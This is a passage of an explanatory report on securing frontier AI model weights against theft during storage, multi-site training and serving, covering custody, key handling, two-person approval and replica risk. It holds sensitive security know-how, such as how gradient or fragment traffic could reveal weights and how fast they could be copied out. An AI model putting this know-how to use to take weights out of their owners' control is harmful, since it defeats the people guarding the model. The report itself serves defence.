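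The Code has no separate category for weights that a training run is changing. "During use" could include training, since a training run must read the weights, but the appendix is unclear on this. Training appears in an objective on reducing sabotage "to model training and use", for which the listed measure is to check training data for signs of tampering. None of the listed measures involves checking whether someone has altered the weights themselves.

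The Code comes close to combining one protection target with different measures. Each developer sets a Security Goal and must protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The appendix lists at least one measure for every objective, but a developer may substitute another if it explains in its report to regulators how the alternative achieves the objective.

This gives developers more freedom than an SP 800-53 parameter, because they can replace a whole measure rather than adjust a value. A developer that cannot run a large training job inside confidential computing hardware, for instance, could propose strict physical isolation instead. The European Commission also asks developers to describe how closely their measures align with outside guidance, and gives RAND's 2024 report as an example. The explanations go to the EU's AI Office, which would have to judge whether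 physical isolation protects a training run as well as confidential computing would.

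## Stored weights: copies, keys and who may release them

A single copy of the weights is easiest to protect in storage. The file can stay encrypted and unchanged, even on a cloud provider's machines, and a whole copy has to leave storage only when someone restores or loads it.

Stored weights are hard to secure because copies build up. Weights in accelerator memory disappear when the machine is switched off, but a file remains until someone deletes it. MLCommons estimates that a large training run writes 155 checkpoints a day, which comes to 13,950 over 90 days. A developer that keeps only one in a hundred still ends up with about 140, or 280 if it backs up each one once.

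### How custody fails

A well-protected encrypted file is hard to use, so a thief is more likely to succeed by finding a copy nobody is looking after or by impersonating someone authorized to open one. Both methods exploit failures of custody, which covers who holds each copy, where it is, who has its keys and who may release it.

Researchers forget about some copies of the weights, and software makes others without anyone noticing. Backup programs copy files on a schedule, and many storage services keep deleted files for some weeks so the owner can recover them. If the developer later tightens access to the original, the new rules may not apply to these copies.

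Copies on researchers' own machines make the weights easier to steal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, divides an attack into phases. Attackers first get in, for example by phishing an employee or stealing a laptop, then widen their access until they can reach the weights, and finally take the weights out. Someone who steals a laptop with the weights on it completes all three phases at once. Thiergart expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

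Encryption does little to stop an attacker who has stolen an employee's credentials, because the storage system decrypts the weights for anyone who logs in with an authorised account.

Insiders don't need to steal credentials. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. These were not weights, and documents are much smaller than a frontier model, but the engineer was still able to remove secrets from a company with a strong reputation for security.

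Keys can also end up beside the files they protect, for example in a configuration file on the same drive. A backup job that copies a whole server may copy both. Even when the files and keys are in different buildings, anyone using an administrator account that controls both systems can get both.

### A custody process from saving to deletion

A sound process tracks each copy from its creation until the developer can account for its deletion. Suppose a researcher wants to study a checkpoint from the sixth week of a training run.

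When the training software saves a checkpoint, it should also add it to an inventory, recording the model, training step, location, key, responsible person and deletion date. People may forget to report copies they make, so the developer also needs to scan servers and laptops for weight files, including individual shards and reduced-precision versions.

Decoys can reveal an intruder doing a similar search. Anthropic uses honeypots, fake resources that no legitimate user has a reason to open. Anthropic does not describe its decoys, but a fake checkpoint would be a natural choice.

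Checkpoints should go only to a few approved locations. Anthropic includes restricted storage locations among its security measures. Each additional location adds administrators, access rules and logs to monitor. But one location is too few, because a fire could destroy the only copy.

Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 building requirements on US rules for rooms that hold intelligence material. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers whenever the room is empty. Locking a drive of model weights in such a container would thus give guards ten more minutes to respond.

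Each checkpoint should have its own key, so that releasing one key does not expose the other 139 checkpoints. A common method is to encrypt the file with a data key and encrypt that data key with a master key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The encrypted data key can be stored safely beside the file. Different people should administer the storage and the module. The developer also needs a protected backup of the master key, because losing that key would make every checkpoint unreadable.

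A researcher requesting a checkpoint should specify which one to release, to which machine, for what purpose and for how long. Once two other people approve the request, the key system releases the data key to that machine, not to the researcher. A log records the request and approvals on a system that none of the three can edit. The decrypted checkpoint is a new copy, so it needs its own entry in the inventory.

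**Deletion.** When the researcher's permission expires, the copy stays on the machine until a person or an automated process deletes it. The developer can overwrite the file, destroy the drive or destroy the encryption key. Anthropic's measures include procedures for securely destroying storage media. Destroying the only key makes every copy encrypted under it unreadable, including forgotten backups, but does not affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

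Proof of deletion is the weakest part of the process. A contractor can certify that it shredded a drive with a particular serial number, and a key system can log the destruction of a key, but neither record proves that nobody made another copy first. An auditor can match releases with deletions. If the log contains 12 releases and 11 deletions, one copy is unaccounted for. This check works only if every copy left storage through the logged process, so proof of deletion depends on an accurate inventory.

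### Approval by two people

Requiring two people to approve a release prevents one person, or one stolen account, from obtaining the weights alone. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it uses this control. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

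In Thiergart and colleagues' version for SL5, called dual authorisation, each developer lists the operations that need it, with emphasis on those involving protected models or their keys. At least one of the two people approving an operation on weights must be a custodian, someone cleared at the highest of five levels of staff vetting. That level involves interviews with the person and their references, intensive monitoring, and restrictions after they leave the job.

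The benefit depends heavily on how many people can take part. Suppose that any two authorised employees can release the weights together, and that each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, whether through bribery or a stolen account. The chance that an attacker controls enough of them is:

| Authorised employees | If one can release the weights | If two must agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
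| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 26.4% |

A two-person rule with 50 authorised employees leaves more risk than letting any one of five people release the weights. A developer should therefore shorten the list of authorised people as well as require a second approval. The two-person rule probably helps less than these figures suggest, because one phishing campaign or one corrupt team could compromise several people at once. An attacker with a single account might also persuade an honest colleague to approve a plausible request.

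Outsiders know little about the size of these groups. In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine technology companies about Chinese espionage, asking how they manage insider threats and whether they can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). They asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals have "direct or indirect privileged access to weights" and how that number has changed (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). The total number of people with such access would be at least as useful for judging a two-person rule.

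#### Enforcing the rule

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to enforce dual authorisation. One is an approval workflow, in which software checks that two people have agreed before it releases the key. This is convenient, but an administrator who can alter the software may be able to bypass the check.

The alternative is split knowledge, in which neither person has enough information to use the key alone. In a simple version, the developer generates a random number *R* as long as the key *K*. One person holds *R* and the other holds *K* XOR *R*, the result of combining the two numbers bit by bit. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key, but applying XOR to both shares recovers it. If either share is lost, the key is lost too. More elaborate schemes can divide a key among five people so that any two can recover it. In every version, the machine that combines the shares briefly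 holds the whole key, so it also needs strong protection.

NIST recommends rotating the people who give approvals, to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider cases where safety requires an immediate response. A developer could keep a rota of custodians on call for urgent requests. Letting one person override the approval rule in an emergency would be easier to arrange but would give attackers a way around it.

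#### What a second approval cannot do

Two-person approval controls who gets access to a checkpoint, but an employee with a legitimate reason to open it might still copy it during the permitted period. The second person who approved the request may never see what happens afterwards.

Anthropic's security target reflects this limit. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without even temporary access to systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. The two-person process applies to exactly this second group. The process is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has made a single hijacked account less useful, but not that the company can stop a determined insider with approved access. When it announced the measures, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

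### Moving the approval in training and serving

Two-person approval suits storage because releases are rare. If researchers request ten checkpoints a month, two people can examine each request properly, and an hour's delay does little harm.

The same two-person rule would not work for every training step. A run that takes ten seconds per step makes 8,640 updates a day. If two people needed even one minute to approve each update, the run would take seven times as long. They would also learn nothing useful from reviewing an update, because each one changes billions of numbers.

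Requiring approval for every saved checkpoint would be little better, at 155 requests a day. Requiring it only for restarts would still mean almost eight a day at Meta's failure rate with Llama 3, and thousands of accelerators would sit idle until the custodians responded. People would probably start approving requests without reading them.

For training, the two people can approve the run before it starts. Their approval would cover the code, the machines that may load the weights and the places where checkpoints may go. The run could then save checkpoints and restart on the same cluster without further approval, but changing the code or sending a checkpoint anywhere else would need new approval.

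Automatic serving needs a similar change, with two people deciding whether to approve each new version instead of each loading of the weights. If each of the invented model's 16 replicas restarts once a day, the service loads weights 5,840 times a year. If the developer updates the serving software weekly and the model monthly, the two people have 64 decisions to make a year. The key system can then give keys automatically to any machine that proves it is running the approved software.

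Anthropic already has some controls of this kind. It requires additional reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, and developers must sign their changes cryptographically. Companies that host its models must have several people review code and must control approval of model deployments. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. For software that can read the weights, an AI review should be in addition to the two human approvals.

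| | Stored | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What two people approve | Each release of a checkpoint or its key | The run's code, machines and checkpoint destinations | Each software version and model release |
| What can happen without them | Nothing that exposes the weights | Updates, checkpoints and restarts within the approved run | Starting and restarting replicas |
| Main weakness | A false reason for a release | Approved code that secretly copies the weights | One bad approval reaches every replica |

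Moving the approval from individual weight releases to software makes each decision rarer but more consequential. A mistaken release from storage exposes one checkpoint to one machine, whereas a mistaken software approval can expose every replica. Approving software also requires different skills, because a manager who can judge a researcher's reason for opening a checkpoint may not be able to find malicious code.

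Controls on physical access need less adaptation. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people to be present in any room with SL5 systems. Watching what a colleague does is practical whether they are handling a drive or an accelerator, because people enter these rooms far less often than software reads the weights.

### Known thefts and leaks

There are few publicly known cases of outsiders obtaining closed weights. Two early leaks involved copies that the developer had already shared. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases, people outside the developer failed to protect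 the weights, so neither case shows how well a developer can protect weights that it doesn't share.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could erase the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published a reply since.

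Even full replies would cover only the attempts that the companies noticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never learn of the theft.

#### What the scarcity of cases can show

There may be few known cases because thefts are rare or because they seldom become public. If the public learned of only one theft in ten, there would be a 59% chance that five independent thefts all stayed secret. If it learned of nine in ten, that chance would fall to 0.001%. Nobody knows the real rate, but it probably differs greatly between thieves. Someone who posts weights on a forum reveals the leak immediately, while a state that wants to use them quietly has a strong reason to hide the theft.

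The record is therefore reasonable evidence that people rarely publish stolen frontier weights, but weak evidence about secret theft by states. Some relevant information is also classified. Axios reports that leading AI companies have given Congress classified briefings.

Strong defences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Defences may have improved since, but if she was roughly right, the most capable states could probably have stolen weights from at least some developers at that time. In that case, they either did not try hard enough or succeeded without the public finding out.

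A competitor may also find it easier to extract a model's capabilities through its outputs than to steal its weights. Alper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. None of the report's five main findings mentions stolen weights, although it also has a classified annex. Extraction leaves the weights where they are, so better custody of stored files would not stop it. It could help explain why known weight thefts are rare, because a company that can get enough of what it wants by querying a model has less reason to risk a break-in.

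## Weights during distributed training

Weights in a training run cannot stay encrypted until two people approve their release, as a stored checkpoint can, because the run has to read and change them every few seconds.

The answers to all five questions about a copy's setting make weights hard to protect during training. Engineers may alter the software that reads and changes the weights in the middle of a run. Checkpoints leave the accelerators many times a day, and a large run can hold hundreds of copies in memory at once. The developer may own or rent the machines, and some developers now spread a single run over several data centres.

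### How a run divides the work

Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters trains on 16,000 accelerators. Training it takes 16 TB of memory, more than one accelerator has, so the software splits the model across several. If 64 accelerators share a copy, each holds 250 GB, which might be a few of the model's layers or a slice of every layer. The 16,000 accelerators form 250 such groups, each with a complete copy.

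The software also divides the training data, so that each group works on different text. A single step goes like this:

1. Each group runs its text through the model. Accelerators with different parts of the model pass intermediate results to each other over chip-to-chip links.
2. The group measures the error in its predictions and works backwards through the model to calculate a gradient for every weight.
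3. All 250 groups average their gradients, an operation called an all-reduce.
4. Each accelerator uses the averaged gradients to update its share of the weights. Every group started with the same weights and applies the same update, so the copies stay identical.

At intervals, the machines also write their shares of the weights and optimizer data to storage as a checkpoint.

Some training runs exchange weights as well as gradients. In the most thorough version of ZeRO, the memory-saving method, each accelerator permanently holds only a small share of the weights and collects the rest from other accelerators just before using them.

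Reinforcement learning also uses inference engines to generate answers during training. hebiao064's *Efficient RL Training* describes slime, a training framework that can run the trainer and the engines on the same accelerators or on separate ones. Sharing accelerators keeps the weights off the network between machines but gives two large programs access to the same hardware.

### Where readable weights appear

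An intruder could find readable weights, or data that reveal them, in four places:

| Place | What is there | When it is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Weights, gradients and optimizer data | Throughout the run |
| Links between accelerators | Gradients and sometimes weights | At every step, unless the links are encrypted |
| Host memory | Checkpoints on their way to storage and, in some designs, a working copy | Briefly or throughout the run, unless the accelerator encrypts them first |
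| Checkpoint storage | Weights and optimizer data | Whenever a file is unencrypted or an intruder can get its key |

A thief who has an older checkpoint could calculate the current weights by recording every averaged gradient since that checkpoint and applying the same optimizer. Links that carry only gradients, not weights, therefore need protection too. Encryption may not be on by default. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*, for example, explains which setting turns on encryption between machines.

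Data can also leak from accelerator memory after a job ends. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (NIST draft SP 800-239) that the next user of a shared accelerator may be able to read leftover data if nobody has cleared its memory properly. A developer that rents machines for a run should therefore have their memory cleared before returning them.

### People, code and traffic around a run

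Training exposes the weights to more people and more new code than storage or a stable inference service does. Engineers fix faults, add monitoring and adjust settings during a run, and some of these changes put new code on machines that hold the weights. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, which is relevant if agents write or launch some of that code.

The draft SL5 standard's rule that all code must be signed would stop an intruder from loading their own program. It would do less against what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which someone combines individually approved operations to leak data. The researchers suggest that the accelerator's firmware could check the order of operations, or that developers could permit only larger blocks of operations that they have verified in advance. It is still unclear whether either method is practical for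 training. Frequent code changes would make both harder, because a new version may need a new approved sequence or another round of verification.

Administrators can also get into each server through its management controller, a small processor that works independently of the main operating system and can restart the machine, change how it starts up and install firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attack on these management systems can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends isolating the management network and giving it the highest level of protection.

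A thief copying weights inside the cluster would be hard to detect from traffic volume. In a common form of all-reduce, each of the 250 groups sends almost twice the size of the gradients, or about 4 TB. Together they send roughly 1,000 TB per step, or 8.6 million TB a day at ten seconds per step. Copying the 2 TB of weights from one machine to another would increase the day's traffic by about 0.00002%. Monitoring volume is more promising at the edge of the cluster, because much less data should leave the cluster and the developer knows how much to expect.

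Weights are worth little early in a 90-day training run, but in the last week they are nearly as good as the finished model, and they may not yet have had any safety training for a thief to remove. The run still needs strong protection from the start, because an intruder who gets in during the first week can wait until the twelfth to steal the weights.

### Checkpoints and faulty hardware

The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards inadequately cover checking and restricting access to checkpoints, and recommends treating the systems that store them as high-privilege.

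The storage that first receives checkpoints should be inside the same protected zone as the training machines. Writing a 14 TB checkpoint every 9.3 minutes takes an average of 25 GB per second, and an attacker could use a connection that fast to steal the 2 TB of weights in 80 seconds. Keeping this storage inside the zone means the fast connection never crosses the boundary. The developer can then move the few checkpoints it wants to keep to an archive over a slower connection.

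Guo and Tomlinson focus more on keeping the run going. They report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. Consistent with this, Meta had about one failure every three hours when training Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour.

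Their draft calls for software that can work around faulty hardware "without compromising the security or integrity of the workload". They suggest spare hardware, active monitoring, and better checkpointing and recovery. One technique, dynamic replay, avoids returning to a checkpoint. If a machine fails partway through a step, the surviving machines recompute only the lost work, using intermediate results they have kept or can recalculate.

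Dynamic replay should improve security slightly, because the run loads stored weights less often, but repairs still carry risks. A replacement machine receives a share of the weights as soon as it joins, and a technician may carry away a faulty server whose drives still hold pieces of a checkpoint. A developer could require attestation (a signed hardware report of what is running) before a replacement joins, and destroy drives instead of returning them to the supplier. Some faulty chips also give wrong results without stopping, so a developer may struggle to tell a fault from tampering.

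The NIST draft leaves much of this to the developer. Its advice on recovery does not cover who may restore a checkpoint or how to check one before the run loads it, and the draft excludes buildings, staff and supply chains. Guo and Tomlinson intend it as groundwork for later guidelines, and it is more useful as a list of problems than as a standard a training cluster could meet.

### Training at more than one site

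Guo and Tomlinson list training across several data centres as a separate threat. They explain that developers do it because a single site has limited space, power and cooling. Several sites together can train larger models faster, make better use of equipment and keep working if one fails. Microsoft, for example, connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train one model together in near real time.

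Attackers could intercept the traffic between training sites or insert themselves between the two ends of a connection. Dedicated cables are less exposed than the public internet, but they still run long distances outside the developer's buildings.

The traffic between sites can be very large. Suppose the invented model trains at two sites with 125 groups each. Even if each site averages its own gradients first and sends the other only the result, at 2 bytes per gradient it sends 2 TB per step, the same size as the weights. At ten seconds per step, each site would send 1.6 terabits per second, or 17,280 TB a day.

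#### Exchanging less data

DiLoCo, a method from 2023 whose name refers to distributed low-communication training, reduces this traffic by letting each site train alone for several steps. After *H* steps, site *m* calculates how far its weights have moved since the last exchange:

Δₘ = θ_old − θₘ

Here θ_old is the weights that all sites shared after the last exchange, and θₘ is the site's current weights. The sites average their values of Δ, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. Each exchange is as large as before, but the sites need *H* times fewer of them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) gives the same approximate saving. Anyone who knows θ_old and intercepts Δₘ can recover the site's current weights by subtraction, without knowing anything about the optimizer.

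A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which avoids bursts of traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) develops this further so that sites no longer have to wait for each other. It uses 24 fragments and exchanges one per step, so the whole model crosses the network every 24 steps. Developers can usually combine such methods with compression, using fewer bits for each number or sending only some of the numbers.

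The table applies these ideas to the invented model. The assumed 16-fold compression is equivalent to sending one bit per parameter instead of 16.

| Exchange between the two sites | Average rate each way | Data sent by each site per day | Time to send all 2 TB of weights at that rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every step | 1.6 Tbps | 17,280 TB | 10 seconds |
| Every 24 steps | 67 Gbps | 720 TB | 4 minutes |
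| Every 24 steps, compressed 16-fold | 4.2 Gbps | 45 TB | 64 minutes |
| Once a day | 185 Mbps | 2 TB | 1 day |
| Once a day, compressed 16-fold | 12 Mbps | 0.125 TB | 16 days |

#### How well it works

Published results are encouraging for small models. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight groups that worked separately. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on tests with images, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a conventionally trained model. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training and matched its results for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

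They also simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Their system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could continue on fewer chips. However, they assumed that each chip failed once a year, more than five times the rate that Meta's figures imply, so the advantage would probably be smaller on more reliable hardware.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports using the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This is better evidence that the method works over real distances, but the hypothetical model is more than 80 times larger.

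*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* argues that combining the sites' work less often makes the combination worse. Each exchange is also still large, and one slow site can delay the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) attempts to fix this by replacing exact agreement between sites with approximate agreement. In tests on models of up to a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to ordinary DiLoCo or slightly behind it.

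#### What low-communication training means for security

Reducing traffic slows theft but does not prevent it. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter model occupy 24 GB, which a connection of 2 to 5 gigabits per second could carry in 38 to 96 seconds. An interceptor might also be able to get the weights from the training traffic, without stealing a separate copy. In the design with 24 fragments, the groups send pieces of the weights themselves, so someone who can read the traffic for 24 steps would collect every piece. The pieces would come from slightly different moments in training, but late in a run they would probably still make a usable model.

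The design also puts weights in more places. A central program that merges the fragments keeps a full copy on machines without accelerators. Each group copies its updated weights into host memory after every step, so the host can send fragments while the accelerators continue training. This conflicts with the SL5 draft's requirement that accelerators encrypt sensitive data before a host can reach it. A developer would have to redesign that part or protect the host and the merging program another way.

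Groups can also join during a run. Douillard and colleagues simulated borrowing spare machines in distant locations as they became available. In the most extreme test, capacity temporarily quadrupled and training took 38% less time. Every group that joins needs a complete copy of the model, so machines borrowed for a few hours would need the same protection as the developer's permanent ones.

### The SL5 single-facility rule

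Thiergart and colleagues allow much less movement between sites. Their draft keeps each Weight Enclave in one facility, requires encrypted drives for transfers above the outbound limit, and bans direct network connections between enclaves at different facilities. They acknowledge that multi-site training "may prove infeasible" under these rules, or may need methods very different from current ones.

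The conflict does not depend much on the exact limit, which the draft does not yet specify. Suppose the sites exchange data every *T* days, and each exchange is a fraction *c* of the size of the weights. A connection just fast enough for these exchanges could carry a full copy of the weights in *T*/*c* days. If the developer wants a theft to take at least a year, it can allow one exchange a year without compression or one every 23 days with 16-fold compression, and neither is likely to be useful for training.

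Carrying drives between the sites avoids the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. The 2 TB of data fits on a single drive, but the delay is a serious problem. At ten seconds per step, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, 360 times the interval that Douillard and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning may suit daily exchanges better because generating and scoring answers can make each step much longer. With ten-minute steps, each site would take only 144 steps a day.

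If the journey adds a further four hours of delay, the sites must either stop training for a sixth of the day or continue and apply each other's changes late. Late updates do little harm when the delay is a few steps, but four hours is 24 ten-minute steps or 1,440 ten-second ones. Daily exchanges between two sites would also require 730 deliveries a year, and each drive would need an inventory entry, a protected key and proof of deletion.

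#### What would settle the conflict

The disagreement depends mainly on whether an encrypted connection between two enclaves can be as safe as a cable inside one. If the encryption works, outsiders can't read the traffic, however fast the connection is. But a state that has compromised the encryption devices at both ends could use a very fast connection to obtain an up-to-date copy of the model within minutes. An intruder in one enclave might also use the connection to reach the other.

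Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance connections can withstand state attackers, even with several encryption devices in series, and say that new evidence could change the requirements. Rigorous attempts to break such connections would help answer the question, especially attempts by government specialists, who may know about attacks that are not public. Without that evidence, the single-facility rule is a reasonable precaution against a billion-dollar state operation, but it would be hard to justify for a developer aiming only at SL3.

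Developers also need to find out whether their most capable models require several sites. If one site can supply enough power for the run, the rule only reduces their flexibility and some of their protection against outages. If it can't, they have to choose between a smaller or slower run and weaker protection for the weights. Douillard and colleagues expect methods like theirs to become necessary as training spreads across distant sites, though they have an interest in that conclusion. Tests on much larger models, with hundreds or thousands of steps between exchanges, would show whether physical delivery is a realistic alternative.

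A developer might avoid part of the conflict by training at several sites at first, then finishing in a single enclave. The SL5 rules apply to models that pass a capability threshold chosen by the developer, and a model early in training may be well below it. The developer would need to test checkpoints often enough to move the model before it crosses the threshold, and the remaining training would have to fit in one facility. An attacker who had altered the code or the weights at one of the early sites could still affect the finished model.

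## Weights on serving replicas

The weights of a finished model stay the same for weeks or months while it answers requests, so serving software needs fewer changes than training software. Only the inference software has to read the weights; the people who run the service don't. A developer could therefore ban interactive logins on serving machines, which would be impractical on a training cluster that engineers have to repair in the middle of a run. The data that has to leave the serving machines is mostly text, which is tiny compared with the weights.

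Other conditions make weights on serving replicas harder to protect. A replica needs decrypted weights in accelerator memory for as long as it runs, and it has to accept input from outsiders, sometimes from anyone with an account. A popular model may need hundreds of replicas, many of them in buildings that belong to a cloud provider or a customer.

Fixed weights also give a thief more time, because pieces copied from serving replicas fit together however long the copying takes, even if they come from different replicas. Pieces copied slowly from a training run may not fit together well, because the weights change during the copying. Suppose each replica of the hypothetical model runs on two machines, with 1 TB of weights on each. A thief who controls one machine has only half the model, but can take the other half from the machine that holds it in any other replica.

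### The life of a replica

When demand rises, a scheduler picks free machines and starts an approved copy of the serving software on them. The machines prove what they are running, receive a key, fetch the encrypted weights from storage, decrypt them and load them into their accelerators. The service then sends them requests. When demand falls or a new model arrives, the scheduler shuts the replica down and frees the machines for other work.

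The people who could reach the weights change along the way:

| Stage | Where there are readable weights | Who could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the machines | Nowhere yet | Nobody, but an operator or supplier could plant software that waits for them |
| Loading | Host memory or a local disk, in some designs | The machine's administrators and operator |
| Serving | Accelerator memory | Anyone who can take over the inference software, and possibly staff with physical access |
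| Scaling up | The new replica, and any snapshot it copies from | Anyone who can add a machine to the service |
| Shutdown | Uncleared memory, disk caches and crash files | The machine's next user, or a repair technician |

Loading is risky because a replica's credentials let it download the weights. An attacker who steals those credentials and can also get the key doesn't have to break into an accelerator. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that its systems reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. That should stop an attacker from using stolen credentials on their own computer, but not on a machine they have taken over inside the approved network.

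Loading 2 TB of weights in five minutes requires 6.7 GB per second, so a developer may keep another copy on each serving machine's local drive to make restarts faster. The developer then has to track, encrypt and delete each of these copies like any other file.

During serving, a user's request normally passes through a login check and safety filters before it reaches the model, and the user sees only the answer. To get the weights through requests, an attacker needs a software flaw that lets them run code on the machine, or a way to leak the weights gradually through the answers. Ordinary maintenance can also expose the weights. When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to a file so that engineers can find the fault. On a serving machine, that file could contain part of the model, and an automatic reporting tool might send it somewhere with much weaker protection.

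When a service scales up, an attacker could add their own machine to it and receive the weights as part of normal operation. Attestation should prevent this if the key system requires it every time a machine loads the weights. However, attestation usually identifies the device and its software but not their location, so a genuine accelerator running approved software in the wrong place could pass. The developer therefore also needs a list of the devices it expects at each site.

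If 500 replicas each restart once a day, the service loads the weights 182,500 times a year. Software therefore has to match releases with deletions, and it can raise an alarm if a machine keeps the weights longer than it should.

### What replication adds

Suppose each of 500 replicas has an independent 0.1% chance per year of a break-in that exposes its weights. The chance of at least one such break-in in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To bring that down to 1%, the developer would have to cut each replica's yearly risk by a factor of about 50, to 0.002%.

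Real replicas are not independent. They usually run the same inference software, get their keys from the same system and give the same administrators access. A flaw in that software is present on all 500 replicas, so an attacker who can exploit it on one can probably exploit it on the rest.

The effect on the risk of theft is slightly counterintuitive. If the whole 0.1% came from a single shared flaw, the chance of losing any replica would be 0.1% and not 39%, because they would all fall together or not at all. For a developer worried about theft, losing all 500 is hardly worse than losing one, since one copy is enough. The trouble is that a flaw in widely used software is likely to be a much bigger risk than 0.1%, and it comes on top of the risks to individual machines. The right-hand column below adds a 5% yearly chance of a shared flaw that exposes every replica:

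| Replicas | Individual risks only | With a 5% shared risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

With these invented figures, cutting the service from 500 replicas to 50 removes most of the risk, but cutting it from 50 to one removes much less because the shared flaw remains. A developer with few replicas should therefore put most of its effort into the shared software and the systems that issue keys.

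Running different software on different replicas would not help against theft. Some of the service would survive an attack, but a thief would have several programs to try and would need to break only one of them to steal the weights. It is safer to run one program that the developer has examined very thoroughly, and one patch can then repair every replica. The case for variety is stronger against an attacker who wants to alter every replica at once.

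### Fewer sites, short-lived credentials and revocation

Putting the same number of replicas in fewer buildings reduces the number of guards, technicians and local networks that the developer has to trust. If each site has a 0.5% yearly chance of a corrupt employee or break-in that exposes the weights, 20 sites have a combined risk of 9.5% and four sites have 2%. The real reduction would be smaller, since a larger site needs more staff. Using fewer sites also slows responses for distant users and weakens protection against outages, and the developer may not find enough accelerators in four places.

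Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen login. Anthropic requires users of its privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. An hour is still enough to copy 2 TB at 4.4 gigabits per second, a modest speed for a data centre. Hourly expiry therefore works much better alongside a limit on outbound data. Hourly expiry also does little against an attacker who controls an employee's laptop and can wait for the employee to log in again.

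Revocation means cancelling credentials, refusing to release more keys and shutting down suspect machines. It works well against someone who only has access to a running model. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key and use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the contractors could access for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody had taken any weights.

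If the contractors had taken the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model. A developer could build a licence check into its serving software, but a thief can run the weights with other software. Releasing a better model only makes the stolen one outdated. Revocation can still help if the thief has an encrypted file but hasn't yet obtained the decryption key.

The stolen copy may also be more dangerous than the product it came from. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of that report, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has more filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. The filters are separate software, so a thief who took the weights from a Fable 5 replica would have Mythos 5. Replicas of both products therefore need the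 level of protection suited to Mythos 5.

### Rented clouds and customers' premises

According to Anthropic, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud provider controls its buildings, repair staff, firmware and the software that divides machines between customers, while the developer controls only who logs in to its own account.

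Using several providers makes a shortage of accelerators less likely, but the weights are then only as safe as the least secure provider keeps them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder, partly because new computing capacity is spread across providers with uneven security. The company also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways to extract a model's abilities.

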